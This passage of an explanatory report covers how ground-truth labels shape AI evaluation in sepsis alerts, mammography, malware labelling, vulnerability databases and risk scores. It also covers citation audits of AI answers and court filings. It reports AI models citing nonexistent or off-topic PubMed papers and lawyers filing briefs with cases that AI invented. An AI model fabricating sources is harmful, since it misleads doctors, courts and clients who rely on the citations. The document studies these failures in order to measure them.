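The lowest AUC, 0.47, comes from a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues and covers only predictions made before treatment started. When later predictions were included, the AUC was 0.62. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score after the order gives the doctor little new information.

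Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They kept the scores hidden from doctors and compared them with three definitions that a computer can apply to patients' records:

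| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The precision and warning times are for alert thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms. A seller could honestly quote any of the three rows, although the number of patients with sepsis more than doubles from the strictest definition to the broadest. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1 but has its highest precision under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition and perhaps also because the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3.

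Even at the best precision, staff would have to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. With the threshold set for Sepsis-3, the model would have flagged about 42,000 of the visits, and about 4,800 of those patients had sepsis.

The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version in four American health systems, with 227,091 hospital visits. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Researchers can evaluate each visit once, counting an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay, or they can evaluate every score by checking whether sepsis followed within four hours. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, precision was 25% by the first method and 4% by the second. A doctor deciding whether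 to add a patient to a watchlist may want the first figure, while a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a colleague needs something closer to the second.

The AUC per visit ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a threshold that works in one hospital can be wrong for another. The study left out some patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, because the model can't score people reliably before a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

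### Labels that depend on treatment

The Sepsis-3 definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, requires signs of organ damage together with a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The culture and antibiotics show that a doctor suspected an infection. If nobody suspects one, a patient with sepsis is counted as not having it, and a model that also missed the sepsis would be scored as correct.

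Alerts can also change the labels. Doctors in the four health systems saw the alerts during the study. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason. The patient then meets the definition, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 infected patients, all will suffer organ damage unless they get early treatment. The model flags 80 of them, and doctors prevent the damage in 30 of those. The records now contain 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 50. Its apparent sensitivity is 71% instead of 80%, and the 30 alerts that helped prevent organ damage look like false alarms.

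Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how much sepsis the hospitals recorded after switching to the new model. They note that these hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the switch was less likely to change doctors' behaviour. But the older alerts may already have been influencing the labels, and comparing the two periods would not reveal this.

Dutta and colleagues hid the scores, so the model couldn't influence its own labels, but doctors' suspicions still could. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics, the AUC fell slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other two definitions of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure that summarises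 precision across thresholds rose, so it isn't clear that the model was worse for these patients. The results do show that the choice of cutoff event matters almost as much as the choice of definition.

The scores in a silent test are hidden and can't affect care, so the test can't measure lives saved. Cull and colleagues compared periods before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version, and found that the odds of death among sepsis patients fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues warn that this drop may only reflect staff noticing more mild cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and the hospital then starts recording 50 milder cases, 2 of them fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to under 15% even though no lives were saved.

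### Cancers that appear later

Breast screening offers a reference that depends less on the first doctor's judgment. If a radiologist misses a growing tumour, the woman will usually find a lump or develop other symptoms eventually. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test AI support for radiologists. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists, and published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to find out whether AI support was clearly worse, and the result showed that it wasn't. The difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

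The researchers then calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including interval cancers. With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers and 82 appeared later, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without it, radiologists found 262 and 93 appeared later, a sensitivity of 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This sensitivity figure can also be misleading because it counts some small cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused the woman problems. Finding more of them raises sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers, since none would have appeared later. Interval cancers are a better guide to what screening missed, but researchers have to wait two years to count them, and by then the developer may have replaced the software.

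### Malware labels from antivirus votes

Security researchers often label programs with the help of VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus products and lists which of them flag it. The researchers then choose how many flags a file needs to be labeled malicious.

Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, used this method to test how well eight language models sort Windows programs. They labelled a program benign if no product flagged it and malicious if at least ten did, and left out programs with one to nine flags. They say that the labels are not definitive ground truth and that the results don't apply to programs on which the products disagree. Analysts most need help with those programs.

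Each model could classify a program as benign, malicious or suspicious, and suspicious programs went to a person for closer study. The best model classified 65% of the malware as malicious and another 12% as suspicious, and it cleared 94% of the benign programs. If every antivirus product had missed a new piece of malware, it would have been labelled "benign", and a model that recognised it would have been marked wrong.

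The votes also change over time. When a new malicious program appears, perhaps two products recognise it on the first day and 30 a month later. Under the rule in *TRIAGE-CPG*, a researcher who collects the file on the first day would leave it out, while one who collects it a month later would label it as malware. Products also withdraw false alarms, so a file that was labelled as malware can later be left out.

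In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu and colleagues recorded the daily votes of 65 products on more than 14,000 files for a year. They found that counting votes against a well-chosen threshold gives fairly stable labels, even though individual products' verdicts change. They also found groups of products whose votes are strongly correlated, so ten flags from one group may all reflect a single company's verdict.

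Waiting for the votes to settle improves the label, but an analyst has to decide on the first day, without the later votes. Researchers can make the test fair by giving the AI only what was available on the first day and scoring it with the later label. They should also record both dates so that others can look up the same votes.

A vote count gives no reason for the label. In *Malaika*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) evaluate their system on Android malware that comes with analyst-confirmed descriptions of its behaviour. One example is an app that reads incoming text messages, puts the sender and message into a request, and later sends it over the internet. Another analyst can follow those steps in the code and dispute any of them. Such labels take far more work to produce than a vote count, and the analyst must still decide whether the behaviour is malicious, since a backup app might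 copy messages with the owner's consent.

### An audit of the US vulnerability database

The US National Vulnerability Database records how severe a software flaw is and what kind of mistake caused it. It classifies the mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of programming and design errors that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Developers of security tools use these labels to train their systems and count how often each kind of error occurs.

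Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, audited the National Vulnerability Database's labels for 15,556 flaws in open-source software. They built an AI system that reads the description of a flaw, the vulnerable code and the repair, then chooses the best-supported label from MITRE's definitions. They did not train it on the database's labels, because it would then tend to repeat the database's mistakes. A separate part of the system rated how serious each disagreement between its label and the database's was.

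| Judgement on the database's label | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Same as the AI system's label | 49.7% |
| Different, but the two categories overlap | 25.0% |
| Different, but defensible | 6.4% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 3.6% |

(These groups account for about 85% of the flaws.)

One contradicted label concerns an encryption program that could generate the same random number twice, which would let an attacker work out a secret key and forge messages. The database listed the flaw under exposure of sensitive information, which is a consequence of the mistake. The catalogue has an entry for the mistake itself, reusing a number that must be unique. A developer who searched the database for examples of that mistake would miss this one.

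The 49.7% measures how often the AI system and the database agree, not how accurate the database is. In a test on 100 hand-labelled flaws, the AI system chose the right label 85% of the time, so it would match even a perfect database for only about 85% of flaws. If the system is equally reliable on the full collection and rarely makes the same mistake as the database, about 58% of the database's labels are the best available ones (0.497 / 0.85). Many of the rest are merely too general or on the border between two categories.

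People reviewed all 564 labels that the system had judged to be contradicted by the evidence and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8% of the whole collection. Their review is firmer evidence than the system's own verdicts, but nobody reviewed the other labels in the same way, so the true number of wrong labels is probably higher.

Simple corrections would not help much, because the 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and nearly 95% of those pairs occurred only once. Labels for critical flaws were no more reliable than labels for moderate ones. The best predictor of a label's reliability was the organisation that assigned it. The database records this, so a developer can at least check the labels from the less reliable organisations first. Nong and colleagues also found updates that replaced a correct label with a wrong one, so a newer copy of the database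 isn't always better.

### Checking what the system did not flag

An audit that looks only at flagged cases can measure precision but not sensitivity. Suppose a company's security system examines 100,000 events and raises 1,000 alerts. Analysts investigate every alert and confirm 200 attacks, so precision is 20%. The company knows of no other attacks, so the system would appear to have caught them all, even if it missed some among the 99,000 events that raised no alert.

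To estimate how many attacks the system missed, the analysts pick 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged events at random and investigate those too. They find 2 attacks. If the sample is typical, the unflagged events contain about 2 × 99 = 198 attacks. In that case, the system caught 200 of about 398 attacks, a sensitivity of about 50%.

Because the estimate is based on only two attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed attacks is wide, from about 24 to about 710. The check shows that the system misses attacks, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 89%.

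A larger sample narrows the range. If the analysts checked 10,000 unflagged events and found 20 attacks, the estimate would still be about 50%, but the interval would run from roughly 40% to 62%. Finding no attacks in the original 1,000 would not have proved the system safe, since the other events could still have included around 300 attacks.

Analysts can save work by checking a larger share of the events that came close to raising an alert than of the rest. If they check one in 10 of the close events and one in 1,000 of the others, each attack they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. This gives a better estimate of the number of missed attacks if most of them are near the alert threshold. However, a single attack found among the low-scoring events adds 1,000 to the total and makes the estimate very uncertain.

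The method also assumes that analysts can recognise an attack. Both the system and the analysts may miss an intruder who uses a stolen password and behaves like the real employee. Hospital staff reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients would have the same difficulty recognising sepsis, although they could at least find patients whose doctors had never ordered a culture.

### Rearrest and reoffending

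Courts can't check a random sample of people for undetected crimes, so developers of risk tools mostly use arrest records. The best-known dispute about such a tool concerns COMPAS, which Northpointe developed to rate how likely a defendant is to offend again, on a scale of 1 to 10.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. Among those with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of another arrest for both groups. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

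Both sets of figures can be right because the recorded rearrest rates differed, at about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When the rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have scores that mean the same thing in both groups and also have equal rates of each kind of error. People have argued ever since about which measure of fairness matters more.

The rearrest data used as the reference had problems that neither side emphasised. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the reporters kept people without a new arrest only if two full years of records were available, but kept people with a new arrest even if their records were shorter. The data therefore included too many rearrested people, and correcting this lowered the two-year rearrest rate from 45% to 36%.

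This matters for judging the tool's accuracy. In 2018 Dressel and Farid calculated that COMPAS was right for about 65% of the defendants in these data. People recruited online who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, and so did a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. With a rearrest rate of 45%, somebody who predicted that nobody would be arrested again would be right 55% of the time, so 65% looks like a modest achievement. With a rate of 36%, the same blanket prediction would be right 64% of the time. Barenstein found that the correction hardly changed COMPAS's own accuracy, so most of its apparent advantage disappears. (A judge could still find the scores useful for telling higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, which overall accuracy measures badly.)

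Even a corrected arrest rate measures arrests rather than offences. Police leave many crimes unsolved and sometimes arrest innocent people. If they catch offenders in one group more often than in another, even a perfect tool can look unfair. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each include 400 who commit another offence, of whom police arrest 300 in group A and 200 in group B, and nobody else.

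| Tool | Group | Flagged | Flagged but not arrested | Share of unarrested people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every new offence correctly | A | 400 | 100 | 14% |
| | B | 400 | 200 | 25% |
| Predicts every new arrest correctly | A | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| | B | 200 | 0 | 0% |

If we judge the tools by arrests, the one that predicts exactly who will offend seems unfair to group B. The other seems flawless, even though it rates group A as more dangerous than group B when both groups are equally dangerous.

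Researchers have tried to avoid the effect of uneven policing on arrest data by looking only at violent crimes, which they assumed police pursue more evenly. Fogliato and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using ten years of police reports of violent crimes from 16 American states. The difference between Black and white offenders in the chance of arrest varied in size and direction with the circumstances of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely from place to place. No single correction factor would therefore fix labels based on arrests. The police reports also omit crimes that nobody reported.

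In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell asked how large a gap between groups in the share of offenders arrested would change a conclusion about a tool's fairness. In two sets of criminal justice data, even a small gap could be enough. This kind of analysis shows which conclusions depend on the number of unrecorded offences, though it can't establish that number. Using convictions instead of arrests would remove some innocent people from the count, but it would also remove offenders whose cases prosecutors dropped.

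### When people act on the prediction

Officials in Broward County could see the COMPAS scores, and judges elsewhere have seen them at sentencing, as in the Loomis case in Wisconsin. A score can therefore affect the arrests later used to test it. Selective labels are a problem when a defendant stays in jail, and officials may also treat people differently after release because of their scores.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people with high scores would be arrested again under ordinary supervision. Probation officers respond to the scores by watching all 100 more closely. This stops 15 of the 40 from offending, but the officers also catch 15 other people whose offences would have gone unnoticed. The record still shows 40 arrests. It looks as if the score was accurate and the closer supervision had no effect, although it changed what happened to 30 people.

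When a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert, the record can't show what would have happened without them. The same is true when a security team cuts an intruder's connection. Security teams can sometimes find out by letting a suspicious program run on an isolated copy of the network, but doctors can't withhold antibiotics from a patient who seems to have sepsis just to test the alert.

Researchers can instead decide at random who sees the predictions, as the MASAI trial did with AI support for radiologists. A hospital could show sepsis alerts on a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare deaths among all patients, which avoids disputes over who had sepsis. With enough wards, the comparison would show whether the alerts save lives on average, but not whether the alert was right for a particular patient who was treated and recovered.

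## Source links and audits of citations

Many AI systems cite sources so that people can check the answers. The sources help only if they exist and support the statements they are cited for, so researchers have begun to audit citations separately from answers.

### From a question to a cited passage

Suppose the owner of a building in South Korea asks whether one of its floors is legally "windowless", since such floors need extra fire equipment. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, use questions like this to test AI systems on Korean fire safety law. A system that ties its answer to sources can work in five steps:

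1. It searches a store of passages for those closest to the question. It may count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. A language model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.
3. The system splits the answer into separate claims, such as "a floor is windowless if its openings cover no more than a thirtieth of the floor area".
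4. A model tests whether a passage supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. The screen shows the passage next to the claim, with its location (the decree and article) and its version (the date on which that text was in force).

Later steps can't recover a passage that the search misses. The fire safety decree contains the one-thirtieth rule but relies on a decree under the Building Act to define floor area, and that second decree shares little wording with the question. Chae and colleagues collected 876 real questions that the National Fire Agency had answered, and the best search method put only about 55% of the relevant passages in its first ten results. That method followed cross-references between provisions, which raised the share from 49% to 53% with one search model but only from 54% to 55% with another.

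When the needed provision is missing, a system should reply that it can't answer from the text it has. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions to test this, each with "cannot be answered" as an option. Models adapted to the field were more likely to invent an answer when a key provision was missing.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of displayed citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support from their citations. Here is an answer about an imaginary blood pressure drug:

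| Statement in the answer | Source attached | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | Two trials | Yes, both do |
| Patients with kidney disease need a lower dose | Package leaflet | Yes |
| The drug is safe in pregnancy | Review article | No, the review doesn't mention pregnancy |
| Doctors should test potassium after two weeks | None | No source to check |

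Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Two of the four statements have support, so recall is 50%. If the developer deletes the review article, precision rises to 100%, but the unsupported claim about pregnancy remains.

The figures also depend on how the evaluator splits the answer into statements. If the last two rows count as one, recall rises to 67% (two out of three).

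*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied these measures to four search products. About 75% of the citations supported their sentences, but only about 52% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations.

Neither measure covers everything that can go wrong with a citation:

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A judgment that no court ever gave | Look it up in an independent index |
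| The source exists but does not support the statement | A paper about a different disease | Read the passage next to the claim |
| The source supports the statement but is out of date | A replaced fire code or an overruled case | Check the version and what happened later |
| The source supports the statement, but contrary evidence is missing | The only favourable trial out of several | Search for evidence against the statement |

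An outdated source still counts as support, and a one-sided answer can score 100% on both precision and recall.

A search can miss a real case, so it makes sense to look elsewhere before accusing anyone of inventing one. Demir and Canbaz, whose test of precedent labels was described earlier, needed the full text of the later judgments in 329 pairs of cases. They found it for only 239 of the pairs in CourtListener, a free collection of American court records. Some of the missing judgments weren't in the collection, and others had references that only a commercial service uses.

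### Medical citations

PubMed, the main American index of medical research, gives every paper its own number, so a program can check thousands of citations quickly. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) used these numbers to audit answers to 36 clinical scenarios about six rare nerve and muscle diseases. When not asked for citations, none of the four models tested gave the number of a relevant paper. The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim.

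| Model | Different numbers cited | Paper on a nerve or muscle disease | Paper in another field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

More than 90% of each model's citations would have passed a check that the paper exists. Ahmed and colleagues consider a citation to the wrong paper worse than no citation, because a doctor who spot-checks a number will find a real paper and may not notice that it is about something else.

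The audit judged relevance by searching the papers' titles for 30 disease terms, so it measured whether a paper was on the right topic and could have rejected a useful paper with an unusual title. The models also produced the numbers from memory, and systems that look papers up can do much better. Ahmed and colleagues mention DeepRare, a rare-disease system that searches as it works, for which physicians rated 95.4% of the references accurate.

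Their own system looks up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts in which each link carries the PubMed number of its source. They compared three ways of answering with the language model GPT-4.1: the model alone, the model with passages from guidelines and abstracts, and the model with facts from the graph.

Three AI judges then rated how verifiable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second round, the judges also received a citation audit that listed which PubMed numbers existed, the papers' titles and whether the papers were relevant.

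| Answers from | Average rating without the audit | Average rating with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| The model with text passages | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| The model with the knowledge graph | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the audit, the judges gave high ratings even to answers that contained almost no PubMed numbers. They also agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict, but with the audit their agreement rose to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges had been rating how well referenced the text looked.

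The second round is weaker evidence that AI judges can assess citations when they have the right data, because the audit nearly gave them the answer. The comparison with text passages was also uneven, because the researchers had removed the citation details from those passages, so the model had no PubMed numbers to copy. A developer could keep the number with each passage, so the result doesn't show that a search over ordinary text must produce unverifiable answers.

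Ahmed and colleagues report 99% "claim-support agreement" for 200 pairs of claims and cited abstracts from the graph-based answers. This figure counts every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, it was on the right topic but didn't make the claim. In one of the two contradictions, the system said an antibody occurred in 6% of patients and cited a paper that reported 4.2%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the answers and judged the pairs.

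Only 37% of the claims had a citation in the text. If the 200 pairs are typical, about a fifth of all claims (0.37 × 0.53) had a citation that directly supported them. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a reader can trace the remaining claims through a stored list of the evidence behind each answer. That list averages 181 facts, so the reader would have to search it for the right one.

Three neurologists who didn't know which system had written each answer rated the graph-based answers as more verifiable, by 0.67 to 1.65 points out of 5. All three worked at the same hospital, and one had helped write the scenarios.

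The researchers also put 15 false statements into the evidence to see whether the model would repeat them. It gave the correct answer in 12 cases, mixed the correct answer with the error in one, and repeated the error in two. One of the repeated errors was a warning against corticosteroids in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard treatment. A doctor could catch this by opening the cited paper, but not by reading the extracted fact on the screen, which contained the error.

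### Automatic verifiers for chest X-rays

Doctors rarely have time to open every source, so developers train models to check citations for them. *Case-Grounded Evidence Verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for chest X-rays. The model receives the findings section of a patient's report, a statement such as "pleural effusion is present", and one or two sentences from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. It decides whether those sentences support the statement for that patient.

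A sentence from a reference work can be true and on topic without applying to the patient. For example, fluid around the lung often blunts the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, but that fact supports a diagnosis of effusion only if the patient's angle is blunted. The researchers therefore included training examples in which the evidence fitted the statement but the patient's report contradicted it.

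In the April 2026 version, the verifier did well with the correct evidence, but its performance collapsed when the researchers removed that evidence or replaced it with evidence from another example. They took this as a sign that its decisions depended on the evidence.

A later, retitled revision tested many more verifiers and showed that this kind of test can miss a serious fault. Six verifiers trained without the contradicted examples also passed the removal and replacement tests, but they checked whether the citation matched the statement and made little use of the patient's report. On a test with pairs of patients, where a verifier that ignores the report scores 0.5, they scored between 0.50 and 0.59. Four of them accepted an average of 83% of AI-written statements that contradicted the report.

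Five general language models with no special training accepted only 23% to 38% of the statements that contradicted the report. But they accepted an average of 83% of the statements that agreed with the report and that the citation didn't support. Eleven verifiers trained on the full set of examples accepted 17% of statements of this second kind. For one model, Qwen3-8B, training reduced the figure from 88% to 12%.

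Without the evidence, eight of the eleven trained verifiers still accepted most of the examples that they should have accepted only with it. The other three, including the model from the April version, rejected most of them, so the earlier collapse wasn't typical of other models. When the supporting sentences came from Radiopaedia articles that the verifiers hadn't seen in training, the eleven accepted between 14% and 71% of correct examples. A verifier might therefore reject many good citations at a hospital that used a different reference work.

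The labels for "supports" are uncertain as well. Two judges in the study decided whether a sentence supports a finding. They agreed on 86.5% of 1,646 combinations, but their kappa was only 0.41.

AI-written X-ray reports can contain many errors for verifiers like these to detect. When six AI models wrote reports on another set of X-rays, the share of their statements that contradicted the radiologist's report ranged from 6% for the best model to 98% for the worst.

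### Checking a diagnosis against guidelines

A diagnosis usually follows from several steps, each of which may look reasonable by itself. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, which checks these steps against clinical guidelines. It is meant for AI agents that order examinations one after another before naming a disease.

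GLEAN first retrieves guidelines for the disease the agent named. A language model then rates how well each step fits them, from 0 to 1. The method converts each rating *s* into log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which are positive when *s* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. It then adds up the log-odds.

Suppose an agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The patient's history fits the guideline well (0.8), the physical examination fits poorly because there is no fever (0.4), and the CT scan fits very well (0.9). The total is 1.39 − 0.41 + 2.20 = 3.18. (GLEAN gives earlier steps slightly less weight, which this example ignores.)

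Read directly as log-odds, 3.18 would mean a 96% chance that the diagnosis is correct. This is probably too confident, because the ratings come from a fallible model and the steps overlap. GLEAN therefore looks at past diagnoses that are already labelled right or wrong and fits a formula to them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* × total + *b*))

If the past cases gave *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.6, the probability would be 73%. When the estimate is uncertain, GLEAN retrieves more guidelines and checks whether a competing diagnosis, such as appendicitis, fits the same evidence.

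Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records for three diseases. It achieved an AUC above 0.94 and a Brier score below 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. When the agent produced several diagnoses and GLEAN selected one, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%.

When the model rated the steps without the guideline text, the totals for correct and incorrect diagnoses did not differ significantly. GLEAN still needs past cases with known answers, so its probabilities depend on how accurate those labels are. It may also underrate a correct diagnosis when a patient's illness doesn't follow the usual pattern.

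### Legal research tools

In the best-known audit of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to retrieval-based products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. By this definition, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The companies have since changed their products, so these percentages don't describe the current versions.

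Later evaluations score the sources separately from the answer. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools with ChatGPT. The legal tools cited better authorities on average, but their answers were about as accurate as ChatGPT's.

In 2026 five specialised assistants entered a challenge on the EU's AI Act. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold report in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) that only two of them consistently did better than general systems with web search or simple retrieval. The organisers had approached about 50 companies, universities and individuals, so the five may not be typical.

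Experts wrote 110 questions for the challenge and listed the articles that a good answer should cite. Reference correctness is the share of those articles that the assistant cites. Reference conciseness falls with every unnecessary article it cites. If the experts expect two articles, and an assistant cites one of them along with three others, its correctness is 1/2 = 50% and its conciseness is 2/(2 + 3) = 40%. Only one of its four citations is on the list, so a precision score based on the list would be 25%.

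These scores compare one list of articles with another. An assistant can get full marks for citing the right article and still misstate what it requires, so the challenge grades the text of the answer separately.

The challenge also shows how quickly legal ground truth can go out of date. Its reference answers reflect the law on 1 May 2026. An amendment with new deadlines and prohibitions took effect on 27 July, while evaluations were still running (they ended around mid-August). An assistant that correctly gave the new deadlines could therefore have lost marks.

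The Korean fire code has the same problem on a larger scale. A 2022 reform split it into two new codes, but Chae and colleagues found that commercial search engines often still rank the old pages first because people have clicked on them for years. To avoid this, Chae and colleagues built their collection from the law in force on 30 April 2025. A displayed date lets readers notice an old version, and developers can also remove replaced texts from the search or mark them as replaced.

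Overruled cases are harder to filter out because the warning appears in a later judgment. In Demir and Canbaz's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case. It recognised about 21 of the 30 cases that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. A real research tool would first have to find those paragraphs.

### Invented cases in court filings

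In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The problem has grown since. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false AI content. By 17 November 2026, the database contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involved people who represented themselves.

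Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026. This total includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives figures for the United States, where Charlotin's database had 526 cases for the whole of 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026 alone. This is more than twice the 2025 pace. It also reports an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in filings:

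| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 53% |
| The case exists, but the filing misrepresents it | 26% |
| The filing quotes words that are not in the judgment | 20% |

A check that only confirmed that each cited case exists would therefore have missed nearly half of the errors. The true share may be higher, since an opponent can detect an invented case with one search but has to read a real judgment to see that a filing misrepresents it.

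These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the databases include only the mistakes that someone noticed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

A trademark case in New York shows how false citations can decide a lawsuit. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a defence lawyer asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claim. According to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Judge Failla found false citations in the brief and ordered the lawyer to explain himself. His explanation appeared to be AI-generated too and contained another false citation. The judge warned him that new technology didn't excuse him from checking his cases. While the matter was still open, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent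 case.

At a hearing on 22 August 2025, the lawyer admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in his first brief, 14 didn't exist, and he had attributed false quotations to some of the others.

On 5 February 2026, the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and, because of his conduct, entered a default judgment against his client. On 9 October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in another attorney's fees and costs. She faulted him for repeatedly refusing to verify the AI's results, and made clear that she had no objection to lawyers using AI for research and writing.

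A reviewer without access to court records can judge only whether a citation looks plausible. Three rounds of AI review did not change that, though they may have seemed careful to him. The AI judges in the rare-disease study had no citation audit and were limited in the same way. Looking up the 60 cases would have exposed all 14 invented ones.

### Evidence behind a security finding

Security analysts mostly cite records from machines instead of publications. If an AI tool reports that an intruder installed spyware on a payroll server, another analyst needs several things to check the finding:

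| Item | What another analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original log lines | Read what the server recorded instead of a summary |
| File hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents | Confirm that they have exactly the same file |
| Code location | Go straight to the function that does the spying |
| Time, with the time zone and any clock error | Put events from several machines in the right order |
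| Name of the collector and the tool | Ask how that person copied the evidence, and repeat the steps |

Investigators have long kept such records. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002), by Brezinski and Killalea, advises them to note who collected each item, where and when, and how far the system's clock differed from universal time. If a payroll server's clock runs ten minutes fast, a file that someone copied at 02:55 appears in the log at 03:05. Unless investigators correct for the difference, they could suspect an employee who logged in on another machine at 03:00, after the file was copied.

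A matching hash shows that a log file hasn't changed since the collector calculated the hash, but not whether an intruder edited it before then.

Malaika, the malware analysis system from the previous section, shows part of this evidence. Qian and colleagues divide the work among several AI agents. One investigates a suspicious part of an Android app and proposes an explanation of what that part does. A second checks whether the code supports the explanation and sends it back if there are gaps. The final report lists each behaviour with the code evidence for it.

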